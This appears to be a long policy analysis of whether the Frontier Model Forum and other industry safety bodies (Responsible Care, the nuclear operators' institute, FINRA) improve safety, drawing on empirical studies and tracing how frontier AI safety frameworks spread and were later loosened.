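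The evidence is mixed. Gao (2019) found that people who adopted low-carbon technology became more concerned about climate change, but noted that there was little evidence on how people's behaviour affects their support for policy. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, studied corporate decisions such as switching to cage-free eggs or sustainable forestry. In their two studies, announcing such a change could increase public support for a law requiring it, though the effect depended on people's political views.

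These results may be compatible, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that required what the company was already doing, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further than the voluntary programme. A company that switches to cage-free eggs shows that the switch is affordable, which makes a law requiring it look reasonable, whereas a modest pollution programme makes a strict pollution law look unnecessary. If that is right, the Forum's work would make a law that copies its members' practices more likely and a stricter law less likely. Critics who say that safety bodies prevent regulation would then be only partly right.

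A safety body can influence how people react to its measures. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviewed the evidence on climate and recommended describing small actions as steps towards a larger goal. An AI safety body that did not want to prevent a law could likewise describe its measures as a stopgap until legislation passes.

None of these experiments was about AI, and the comparison with a carbon tax is imperfect. A carbon tax makes voters' petrol and heating more expensive, which gives them a reason to accept a cheap substitute. Most voters would not notice the cost of testing requirements for a few AI companies. But voters know even less about AI testing than about carbon taxes, so they may be easier to reassure. Researchers could test this directly by telling half of a sample that the leading developers had set up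 a safety body, then asking everyone whether the government should require independent testing before a model's release. Given the Malhotra result, they could add a version in which one well-known developer had refused to join.

### Seventeen interviews about influence

Companies can influence policy in ways other than shaping public opinion, and much of this happens in private. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people who see it happen, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at American, British and EU think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They were anonymous, which made it easier for them to talk about powerful companies.

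Wei and colleagues drew up a list of 15 channels of influence from earlier research, showed interviewees an early version, and asked which mattered most in AI policy and whether any were missing. The table lists the six channels interviewees named most often, along with procedural obstruction, which only one interviewee mentioned.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies frame the problem, set priorities, or supply the default standards and measurements |
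| Advocacy | 13 | Companies put their case directly to officials in meetings, hearings, lobbying and social events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund or promote researchers, who then influence officials |
| Information management | 9 | Companies choose which facts officials see, or mislead them |
| Status | 7 | Officials adopt the views of people they look up to, such as well-known technical experts |
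| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence journalists or pay for coverage |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies deliberately delay the work of regulators or standards bodies |

The other channels include the revolving door between government and industry jobs, and campaign donations. Companies can also flood officials with similar comments, run public relations campaigns, or benefit from shared backgrounds and friendships. Companies can influence private organisations that do a regulator's work, such as auditors and standards bodies. Wei and colleagues left private threats out of their discussion because they thought them less relevant in the United States.

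The counts measure how many interviewees thought a channel was important, not how often companies use it or how often it changes a law. Seeing the list may have prompted some answers, and agenda-setting is so broad that few experts would leave it out. The sample also lacks the companies' perspective.

Agenda-setting is still the channel that best fits the Forum, because much of its work is providing standards and measurements. One interviewee thought that "by far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", and that governments tend to defer to it. Wei and colleagues were discussing trade associations, which mostly lobby against regulating general-purpose AI, but the Forum also tells officials what its members agree on, including in its 2025 brief on an emerging industry consensus about biosafety thresholds. The interviewees' point about consensus parallels the finding that voluntary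 programmes work best when the whole industry joins.

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried more about weak or absent rules than about strict rules that block competitors. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought developers were not yet seeking rules that keep competitors out because they had not turned their models into successful products. That was reasonable in early 2024, but the leading developers now have large businesses to protect. Another thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model costs a billion dollars. That is a good argument about companies that train the largest models from scratch, but it does not cover those that use distillation to copy them cheaply.

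A former congressional staffer shared the critics' suspicion that large companies support regulation when it would require what they already do and force competitors to catch up. Another interviewee thought some companies could sincerely want to protect public health and safety.

The interviews are out of date in other ways. None of the experts suggested that companies were seeking capture through the structure of regulation, which Wei and colleagues define to include weaker federal rules that preempt state laws. The following year, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. When the interviews took place, no government in the US, UK or EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts also had little to say about enforcement.

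Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, collected documented cases instead of expert opinions and identified 249 instances of mechanisms they associate with capture. Two of the most common categories were influence over how people talk and think about AI, which is close to agenda-setting, and avoiding the law, which covers violations and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The arguments that most often accompanied the cases were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

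Birhane and colleagues want governments to treat capture as an emergency, while Wei and colleagues warned against declaring AI policy captured while the debates were still going on. Some of the disagreement comes from the two years between the studies, but much of it comes from what each team counted. Wei and colleagues, like Carpenter and Moss, call industry influence capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public. A company can break privacy law without changing it, and Birhane and colleagues' count of 249 instances does not show how many attempts to influence policy failed. Their list is more useful as a guide to where to look. It includes retaliation against whistleblowers, researchers and lawmakers, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. None of the channels named most often in the 2024 interviews covers such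 retaliation.

### How much agreement the Forum inherited

The Forum's supporters say that it builds norms, so it matters how much companies and experts already agreed on. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts at the leading AI companies, in universities and in civil society what those companies should do. Of the 92 experts they invited, 51 responded. They published the results in May 2023, about two months before the Forum was founded.

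Respondents on average agreed with all 50 statements in the survey. About 98% agreed, somewhat or strongly, that companies should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit their models, restrict unsafe uses and carry out red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Those practices overlap heavily with the Forum's later membership criteria, so the Forum should get little credit for persuading people that they are a good idea.

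It could still deserve credit for working out the details, because two people can both support third-party audits but disagree about whether the auditors should be able to stop a release. Agreeing with a one-line survey statement also doesn't oblige a company employee to find the money or delay a product. The survey may overstate the agreement too, since 41 of the people invited did not respond and those who did may have been keener on safety measures.

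Turning agreement into changed behaviour is harder, and the Partnership on AI, an older joint body, had trouble with it. Large technology companies founded the Partnership in 2016 to develop good practice, and invited non-profits and academics to join. Access Now, a digital rights group, left in 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically.

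Access Now's departure is weak evidence about the Partnership as a whole, because Access Now had an incentive to justify leaving and many other non-profits stayed. But its decision reflected the judgement of an independent member that had seen the Partnership from the inside. No independent group can join the Forum, see how it works and leave in protest, because its members are all companies that develop frontier models.

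## Results of industry safety bodies in chemicals, nuclear power and finance

Nobody can yet measure how much the Frontier Model Forum has changed the safety of AI, because it is only three years old and the disasters it most wants to prevent are rare. Older industries have better data, because governments have long made chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators and American stockbrokers report pollution, accidents or misconduct.

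### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

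The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it decided how much and which kind, and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes, and that one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

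Manufacturers founded the association in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation, and it was still committed to keeping outsiders from intervening in the industry. Responsible Care was therefore a safety programme run by a lobbying group, so safety work and lobbying were more closely combined than at the Forum, which says it does not lobby.

King and Lenox (2000) followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions that plants had to report by law and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. Because large plants usually pollute more than small ones, they estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit and scored each plant against that estimate. If similar plants usually emit 100 units, a plant that emits 130 scores badly and one that emits 90 scores well.

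Dirtier firms were more likely to join the programme, and members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, but that test is weak because it depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They found no sign of a benefit, but were more cautious about saying that the programme did harm.

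The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After Responsible Care began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it. If so, a safety body can raise an industry's minimum safety standards without improving its own members much. But publicity from the emissions reports that Congress had begun to require could have had the same effect.

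Members may also have improved slowly because their plants were harder to clean up. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables, which here are influences on a company's decision to join that don't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose local politicians in New Jersey press Dow to clean up its plant there. Dow may then find it cheaper to join Responsible Care, which also brings its Louisiana plant into the programme, but the politicians have no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana.

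Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied pollution at 3,278 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase equalled nearly four years of the average decline.

The exact figure is not robust. In an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used a smaller sample, measured air pollution per employee, and estimated an effect between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase. That range includes zero, and even its most favourable end is a small improvement. On the safety floor, they found that the programme had a better effect on plants that had been dirtier, possibly because other members put pressure on them. But the reduction was statistically clear at only about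 1% of members' plants.

### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. The study covered 2,963 plants and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

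Members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The reduction appears only after adjusting for the kind of firm that joined. To make this adjustment, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a law that forced some companies to cut hazardous air pollutants whether or not they were members. Joining cost these companies less because they had already paid for part of what the codes required. The law should have affected accidents only through membership, since equipment that filters exhaust gases has little to do with whether a worker falls or a tank explodes.

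There are good reasons to doubt the 69%. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran on the same research, estimates that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, nearly four times the rate for non-members. Members' plants were larger and more polluting, which could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. The equivalent figure for accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the codes is 6.70, which cannot be right because those accidents are a subset of all accidents. Both results were also significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant.

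Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also tried a simpler method, pairing members' plants with similar plants outside the programme. Members' plants had 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of a little under 30%, which is easier to believe. The method assumes that the data captured every important difference between the paired plants. Dirtier and more hazardous firms tended to join, so a missed difference would more likely have led the study to understate the programme's benefit than to overstate it.

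Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution because the two affect a company's costs differently. An accident damages the plant and leads to claims and higher insurance bills, and managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention. Responsible Care made chief executives sign reports on their companies' safety, and executives from the leading firms pressed the others at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and because the law did not restrict many of the pollutants, the company might get nothing back.

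By that reasoning, an AI safety body should do best on dangers that cost its members money, such as tricks that defeat every company's safeguards. It should do worse at getting members to delay a profitable model that might help someone make a pathogen, because that is much more like cutting pollution than preventing an explosion.

### Outside certification

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, overhauled the programme in 2002. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a defender of the programme who answered King and Lenox's criticism by pointing to new management systems and a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to have independent auditors certify its management system every three years. Certification required a company to have a system for setting and checking its goals, but did not require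 any particular level of emissions.

Third-party certification was close to what critics of the early programme had asked for, but two studies found no measurable benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members and non-members before and after certification was introduced, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

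Certification may have had little left to achieve. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a conference paper by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), reports that laws and regulations covered 13% of the activities in the original codes in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study by Givel, who used the association's confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If that was the aim, it mostly failed, because governments did regulate the industry, although the programme may have delayed some rules or weakened others.

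The chemical industry's self-regulatory programme may have done more for the industry's reputation than for its members' pollution record. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis, and less after the industry founded the programme. If accidents fell, outsiders may have been right to worry less about the rest of the industry. But the members' pollution record didn't justify more trust, so this is some of the best evidence that a safety body can protect companies' reputations without making them safer in the way the public expects.

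In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel looked more directly at when companies keep such promises. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the government to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

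That last result weakens the case that voluntary commitments will reform the laggards in AI. The finding about threats is harder to apply, because companies usually set up safety bodies when they expect legislation. It may mean that steady inspection works better than a single warning, since a company can satisfy a warning by making a promise. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

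### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 prompted the nuclear industry to organize its own safety efforts, as Bhopal later did for the chemical industry. Within months, the utilities that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams inspect each plant, compare it with the best practice elsewhere, and give it a score from 1, the best, to 4. The institute does not publish the results. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chairman of American Electric Power, which owned a nuclear plant, called the involvement of chief executives the key to the institute's success.

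The best-known study of the institute is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title comes from the institute's founding chairman, who said after the accident that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". The licensees depended on each other partly because of public opinion and partly because of money. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners must help pay for the damage from a serious accident at any owner's plant. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power and is scathing about its government regulator, says a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

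The institute can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. According to King and Lenox, the institute has twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, investigated in 1991 and found no evidence that the commission had stopped doing its own inspections, which would have been worrying. It did find cases in which the commission had not issued a safety notice because the institute had already warned the industry.

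Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Its admirers usually cite the electricity reactors produce as a share of what they could produce, which rose from about 60% one year after the accident to above 90% by the late 2000s. Well-run plants break down less, so this is some evidence of better management. But the figure measures reliability rather than safety, and an operator could also raise it for a while by putting off repairs.

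The United States has not had another accident like Three Mile Island, as we would hope if the institute worked, but this doesn't rule out a good deal of remaining risk. The country has had roughly 100 reactors for 45 years, or about 4,500 reactor-years. If each reactor had a one in 4,000 chance of a serious accident per year, there would still be about a one in three chance of having none in that time.

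It is even harder to say how much of any improvement is due to the institute. All the utilities joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, a problem Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out for concentrated industries in general. Government regulation of reactors also became stricter after the accident. Even in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an interview about the institute's own work, Place gives the utilities most of the credit and names a research institute, a trade association and an insurer among the other bodies that helped. Official accounts of the institute aren't fully independent of it either. The title page of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) lists both the regulator and the institute as authors.

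The evidence for the institute therefore comes from Rees's account of how it works and the judgement of people in the industry. It is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care, although the institute is almost certainly the better body.

### Finance

AI companies now cite the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, as a model for a body of their own. It is a private organisation funded by the brokerage firms it oversees. The law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to it, which is not the case for Responsible Care or the nuclear institute. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine people or ban them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA also runs BrokerCheck, a public website where customers can look up a broker's record.

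In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used those records to follow every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. They found that 7% had a record of misconduct, which included paying to settle a customer's complaint and losing a job over alleged wrongdoing. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers caught lost their jobs, but many found work at another firm, usually one that already employed more people with records of misconduct.

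Individual firms often punished misconduct, but the industry let offenders move to other firms. A safety body is supposed to solve that problem. Still, the study cannot show that FINRA failed, because there is no group of similar advisers that FINRA does not oversee. Misconduct might have been much worse without it. The 7% figure is also only approximate, since some firms settle weak complaints to save legal fees and some customers never notice that an adviser has cheated them.

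Public records of complaints against brokers were also incomplete. Brokers could ask arbitrators in a system run by FINRA to delete customers' complaints. *Deleting Misconduct* (Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob, 2021) found that arbitrators granted most of the requests they decided, although they were supposed to do so only in unusual cases. Brokers who had a complaint deleted were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct later. If the arbitrators had deleted only false accusations, these brokers should have behaved about as well as everyone else, so some of the deleted complaints were probably true.

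FINRA has since tightened both systems. A rule approved in 2021 lets it require firms with unusually bad records to set aside money they cannot freely spend. Since 2023, a broker who wants to delete a complaint has generally needed the unanimous agreement of three randomly chosen, specially trained arbitrators, and state regulators can take part in the hearing. Researchers found the weaknesses because FINRA's records were public, and a government agency had to approve the new rules. An AI body that kept its members' records private, as the nuclear institute does, would be much harder for outsiders to correct.

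### What the better bodies have in common

Andrew King, who worked on two of the chemical industry studies, says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the features of effective programmes include pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, impartial checks on whether members comply, and a forum for changing the rules. The table compares the four bodies on these and related points.

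| | Responsible Care before 2002 | Nuclear institute | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | Members themselves | Teams of visiting experts | FINRA's own inspectors | No regular inspection in its published criteria |
| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | Poor ratings, pressure from peers, a report to the regulator | Fines, suspension, a ban from the industry | None in its published criteria |
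| Government's role | Regulated the industry separately | Licenses reactors and can shut them | Approves rules and reviews penalties | No formal role in the Forum |
| Staying outside | Easy | Difficult, because of insurance | Illegal for most firms | Easy |

The Forum looks most like early Responsible Care, with some advantages. It has six members instead of well over a hundred, so each can see more of what the others do. Its admission criteria should also keep out companies that only want cover, whereas Responsible Care attracted more polluting firms.

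When one AI company has a disaster, the reputations of the others suffer too. Shared reputation seems to be enough to get a safety body started, since both Responsible Care and the nuclear institute followed accidents, but it isn't enough to make one work. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can help its members by changing what people think of the problem instead of fixing it, which a group of fishermen protecting a fishery can't do. Nuclear operators had stronger reasons to care about each other's plants because they would have to pay for each other's accidents, an arrangement AI companies don't have.

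Nuclear operators also had less reason to cut corners, because government regulation limited competition between them. A utility could share its training methods with another without losing customers. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, so a body that asked them to delay releases would be asking much more of them than the nuclear institute ever asked of its members.

The Forum cannot add some of the missing features on its own. Barnett and King note that antitrust law often prevents industry bodies from punishing their members, since competitors who can fine or exclude each other could also fix prices. Permission to inspect and penalise members would matter more than the guidance on sharing information that Meserole asked for. FINRA has such permission only because Congress placed it under a government agency.

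After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a US presidential commission considered an oil industry body based on the nuclear institute. The commission's co-chairman said the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The evidence from these industries supports him, since none of it shows a voluntary body succeeding without a regulator behind it. The accident reductions under Responsible Care, if real, also happened in an industry that the government was already inspecting.

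Even the nuclear institute may now be losing influence over its industry. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join. The institute's early members were established utilities that all had reactors to protect, and a company that has yet to build one has less to lose. Some AI companies already remain outside the Forum. Insurers or large customers could press them to join by refusing to deal with non-members, but that would also give the Forum's members a way to shut out competitors.

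## Whether safety frameworks spread from leading AI developers to the rest

AI developers report nothing comparable to the chemical industry's pollution figures, but many publish safety frameworks. Each framework has an author and a date, so we can check whether the practice began among the Frontier Model Forum's members and whether the Forum helped spread it. But a framework is only a promise, and a company could publish a good one and ignore it.

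### Who published, and when

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, two months after it co-founded the Forum. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had introduced the concept that year, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

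On 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, had promised to publish safety frameworks. The UK government said in its press release that the companies had also promised, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The frameworks were due at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to a policy brief copied on Longterm Wiki. Four more companies signed later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials were still adding names on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline.

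The table covers the twenty signatories and DeepSeek, which did not sign. The last column gives the number of nine common elements that each framework contained in METR's latest comparison, from December 2025.

| Developer | Joined the Forum | First framework | Common elements (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2023 | September 2023 | 9 |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | December 2023 | 9 |
| Google | July 2023 | May 2024 | 9 |
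| Magic | Not a member | Mid-2024 | 7 |
| Naver | Not a member | Mid-2024 | 5 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | February 2025 | 9 |
| Meta | May 2024 | February 2025 | 9 |
| Amazon | May 2024 | February 2025 | 8 |
| G42 | Not a member | February 2025 | 9 |
| xAI | Not a member | February 2025 (draft) | 6 |
| Cohere | Not a member | February 2025 | 4 |
| Nvidia | Not a member | By March 2025 | 5 |
| IBM, Samsung | Not members | Related documents only | – |
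| Mistral, Inflection, Technology Innovation Institute | Not members | None by December 2025 | – |
| Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI | Not members | None by December 2025 | – |
| DeepSeek | Not a member | None by December 2025 | – |

Ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published the safety frameworks they promised. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists no framework for six of the others. Of the remaining two, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

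All three Chinese signatories were among the six. Frameworks had spread from a few leading firms to most large Western developers, and to Naver in South Korea and G42 in Abu Dhabi, but not to the Chinese companies whose models are close to the frontier. If the industry's minimum safety standard depends on those companies, frameworks have done little to raise it.

### What the later frameworks copied

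METR drew up its list of elements in 2024 from the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, so it works as a test of what later companies took from the first three. Six of the twelve companies with frameworks belong to the Forum.

| Element | Forum members (of 6) | Non-members (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 6 | 6 |
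| A plan for updating the policy | 6 | 6 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 6 | 5 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 | 3 |
| Set times for testing | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 6 | 1 |

Every company copied the elements that commit it to the least, such as a promise to update its policy. In December 2025, the METR index listed a revision date for only four of the twelve frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

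A commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in testing is the element that the fewest companies copied, and it may be the most important. Without it, a company can keep every other promise in its framework and never have to strengthen its safeguards. For example, a company might promise stronger safeguards once its model can help a novice make a known pathogen. If it tests the model only by asking plain questions and the model refuses, the company can record that the model is below the threshold, even though a determined user who gets round the refusals might find that it is above.

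The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy an excessively dangerous model, so their frameworks should specify when they would stop development and when they would stop deployment. By METR's count, only six of the twenty signatories had conditions for both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and G42. Anthropic rewrote its conditions less than three months later.

The frameworks also cover different dangers. Eleven of the twelve include chemical or biological weapons. Only six include the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though the first three frameworks all do. Cohere's framework lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure computer code, which are real harms but mostly not the ones the Seoul summit was about.

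The thresholds look similar in the frameworks that cover biological weapons. Anthropic's is a model that significantly helps people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use such weapons. Microsoft's is a model that gives meaningful help to someone with a similar education, and G42's is one that enables someone with only introductory biology to make them. Microsoft and G42 had written theirs by February 2025, three months before the Forum's brief on an emerging consensus about thresholds, so at least some of the agreement existed before the brief. The Forum's members could have reached that agreement in private discussions there, but G42 was not part of those discussions.

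Even the large companies have not adopted each other's best practices. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that a company adopting every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median score.

### Whether the Forum caused the spread

On its face, the comparison of members with non-members favours the Forum. Members had 53 of a possible 54 elements and non-members had 36. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were bound to have every element, since the list was drawn from their frameworks, but Microsoft, Meta and Amazon still had 26 of 27 between them.

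Forum members were also more likely to publish a framework at all. All six have one, compared with six of the fourteen signatories outside the Forum. Three of the members, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, had not published theirs before the Seoul summit. If each of them had had the same 6-in-14 chance as a non-member, the chance of all three publishing would have been only about 8%, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

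The selection effect is a much better explanation. The Frontier Model Forum's admission criteria favour companies that were already likely to write a framework. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are also among the world's richest companies and can afford the staff to write a thorough one, whereas Magic is a start-up. IBM and Samsung are rich too, but neither trains models close to the frontier, so they had less to cover in a framework.

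G42 makes it harder to credit the Forum with the spread of safety frameworks. The company never joined, yet its framework contains all nine elements, one more than Amazon's.

The dates fit even less well with the idea that the Forum caused companies to publish safety frameworks. Microsoft helped found the Forum in July 2023, Meta and Amazon joined on 20 May 2024, and xAI, Cohere and G42 never joined. If membership had pushed companies to publish, Microsoft should have published first, but all six published in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. A shared deadline explains this much better than membership does. Meta and Amazon joined the day before the Seoul commitments, so for them the effect of joining is almost impossible to separate from the effect of the commitments.

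The timing of the Forum's own publications supports the same conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists its first paper on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024, three months before the deadline, and one on thresholds on 7 February 2025. A longer series of technical reports on frameworks began that April, when most companies had already published theirs. Only the November paper came early enough to help companies that were still drafting, and it may partly explain why the later members' frameworks were so complete. The paper was public, so if non-members also used it, the gap between members and non-members understates the Forum's contribution. The Forum may have improved some frameworks, but it seems to have had little effect on which companies wrote one.

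Signing the pledge was not enough either, since eight signatories did not keep it. Most of the companies that kept it had something else in common, such as a large business in the United States or Europe, where governments and journalists were likely to ask about the pledge.

In its post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks, and that they did so within a few months of its own. OpenAI followed after three months and Google DeepMind after eight. Both could also have been responding to METR, which had proposed the idea to the whole industry and still offers to help companies write their frameworks. Anthropic's claim is plausible, but Anthropic has an interest in it, and the timing would look the same if METR had prompted all three frameworks.

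New law cannot have caused the first frameworks directly, although companies may have expected it. California's law requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the EU's code for general-purpose AI, both came after February 2025. These rules matter more now because they make it harder for a company to withdraw its framework altogether. OpenAI has written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to match both sets of rules, and says in it that its older Preparedness Framework will continue to cover practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses a separate document for its legal duties.

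If a law requires a company to comply with whatever it publishes under that law, every ambitious promise it makes there becomes a legal risk. The company therefore has a reason to keep two documents, with only the minimum in the legal one and its more ambitious promises in a voluntary one that it can change whenever it likes.

Customers seem to have influenced what some frameworks cover more than whether they exist. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and its list of dangers resembles what a corporate buyer would worry about. Nvidia, which also sells to businesses, includes unlawful discrimination at scale in its list.

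Investors could have spread the practice from one company to another. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, which might help explain why G42, an outsider, has a framework so much like a member's. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. Investors can also push companies away from safety. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that even a company that starts out caring about safety faces pressure to maximise profit, because it needs money and computing power to stay at the frontier.

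Staff who changed employers probably carried some ideas with them too. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the two companies published the first two frameworks. However, published frameworks don't show who brought which idea, so this explanation is plausible but hard to test.

### How the leaders loosened their frameworks

A framework that spreads can also get weaker, and the clearest example comes from Anthropic, which published the first one. Its original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

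The policy changed several times before Anthropic gave up that commitment. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the dates and the reasons:

- In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. It also dropped a promise to protect its less capable models against distillation, since those models had not reached potentially harmful thresholds.
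- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one.
- In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model, from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month.

Each reason is sensible on its own. Anthropic argued, for instance, that someone seeking help with a biological weapon was more likely to get past a model's safeguards with a clever prompt than to steal the model. But Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the month it first had to meet it, so outsiders cannot be sure that the new reasoning led to the change. Other changes made the policy stricter. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research, and in March 2025 it added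 one for models that can help state weapons programmes.

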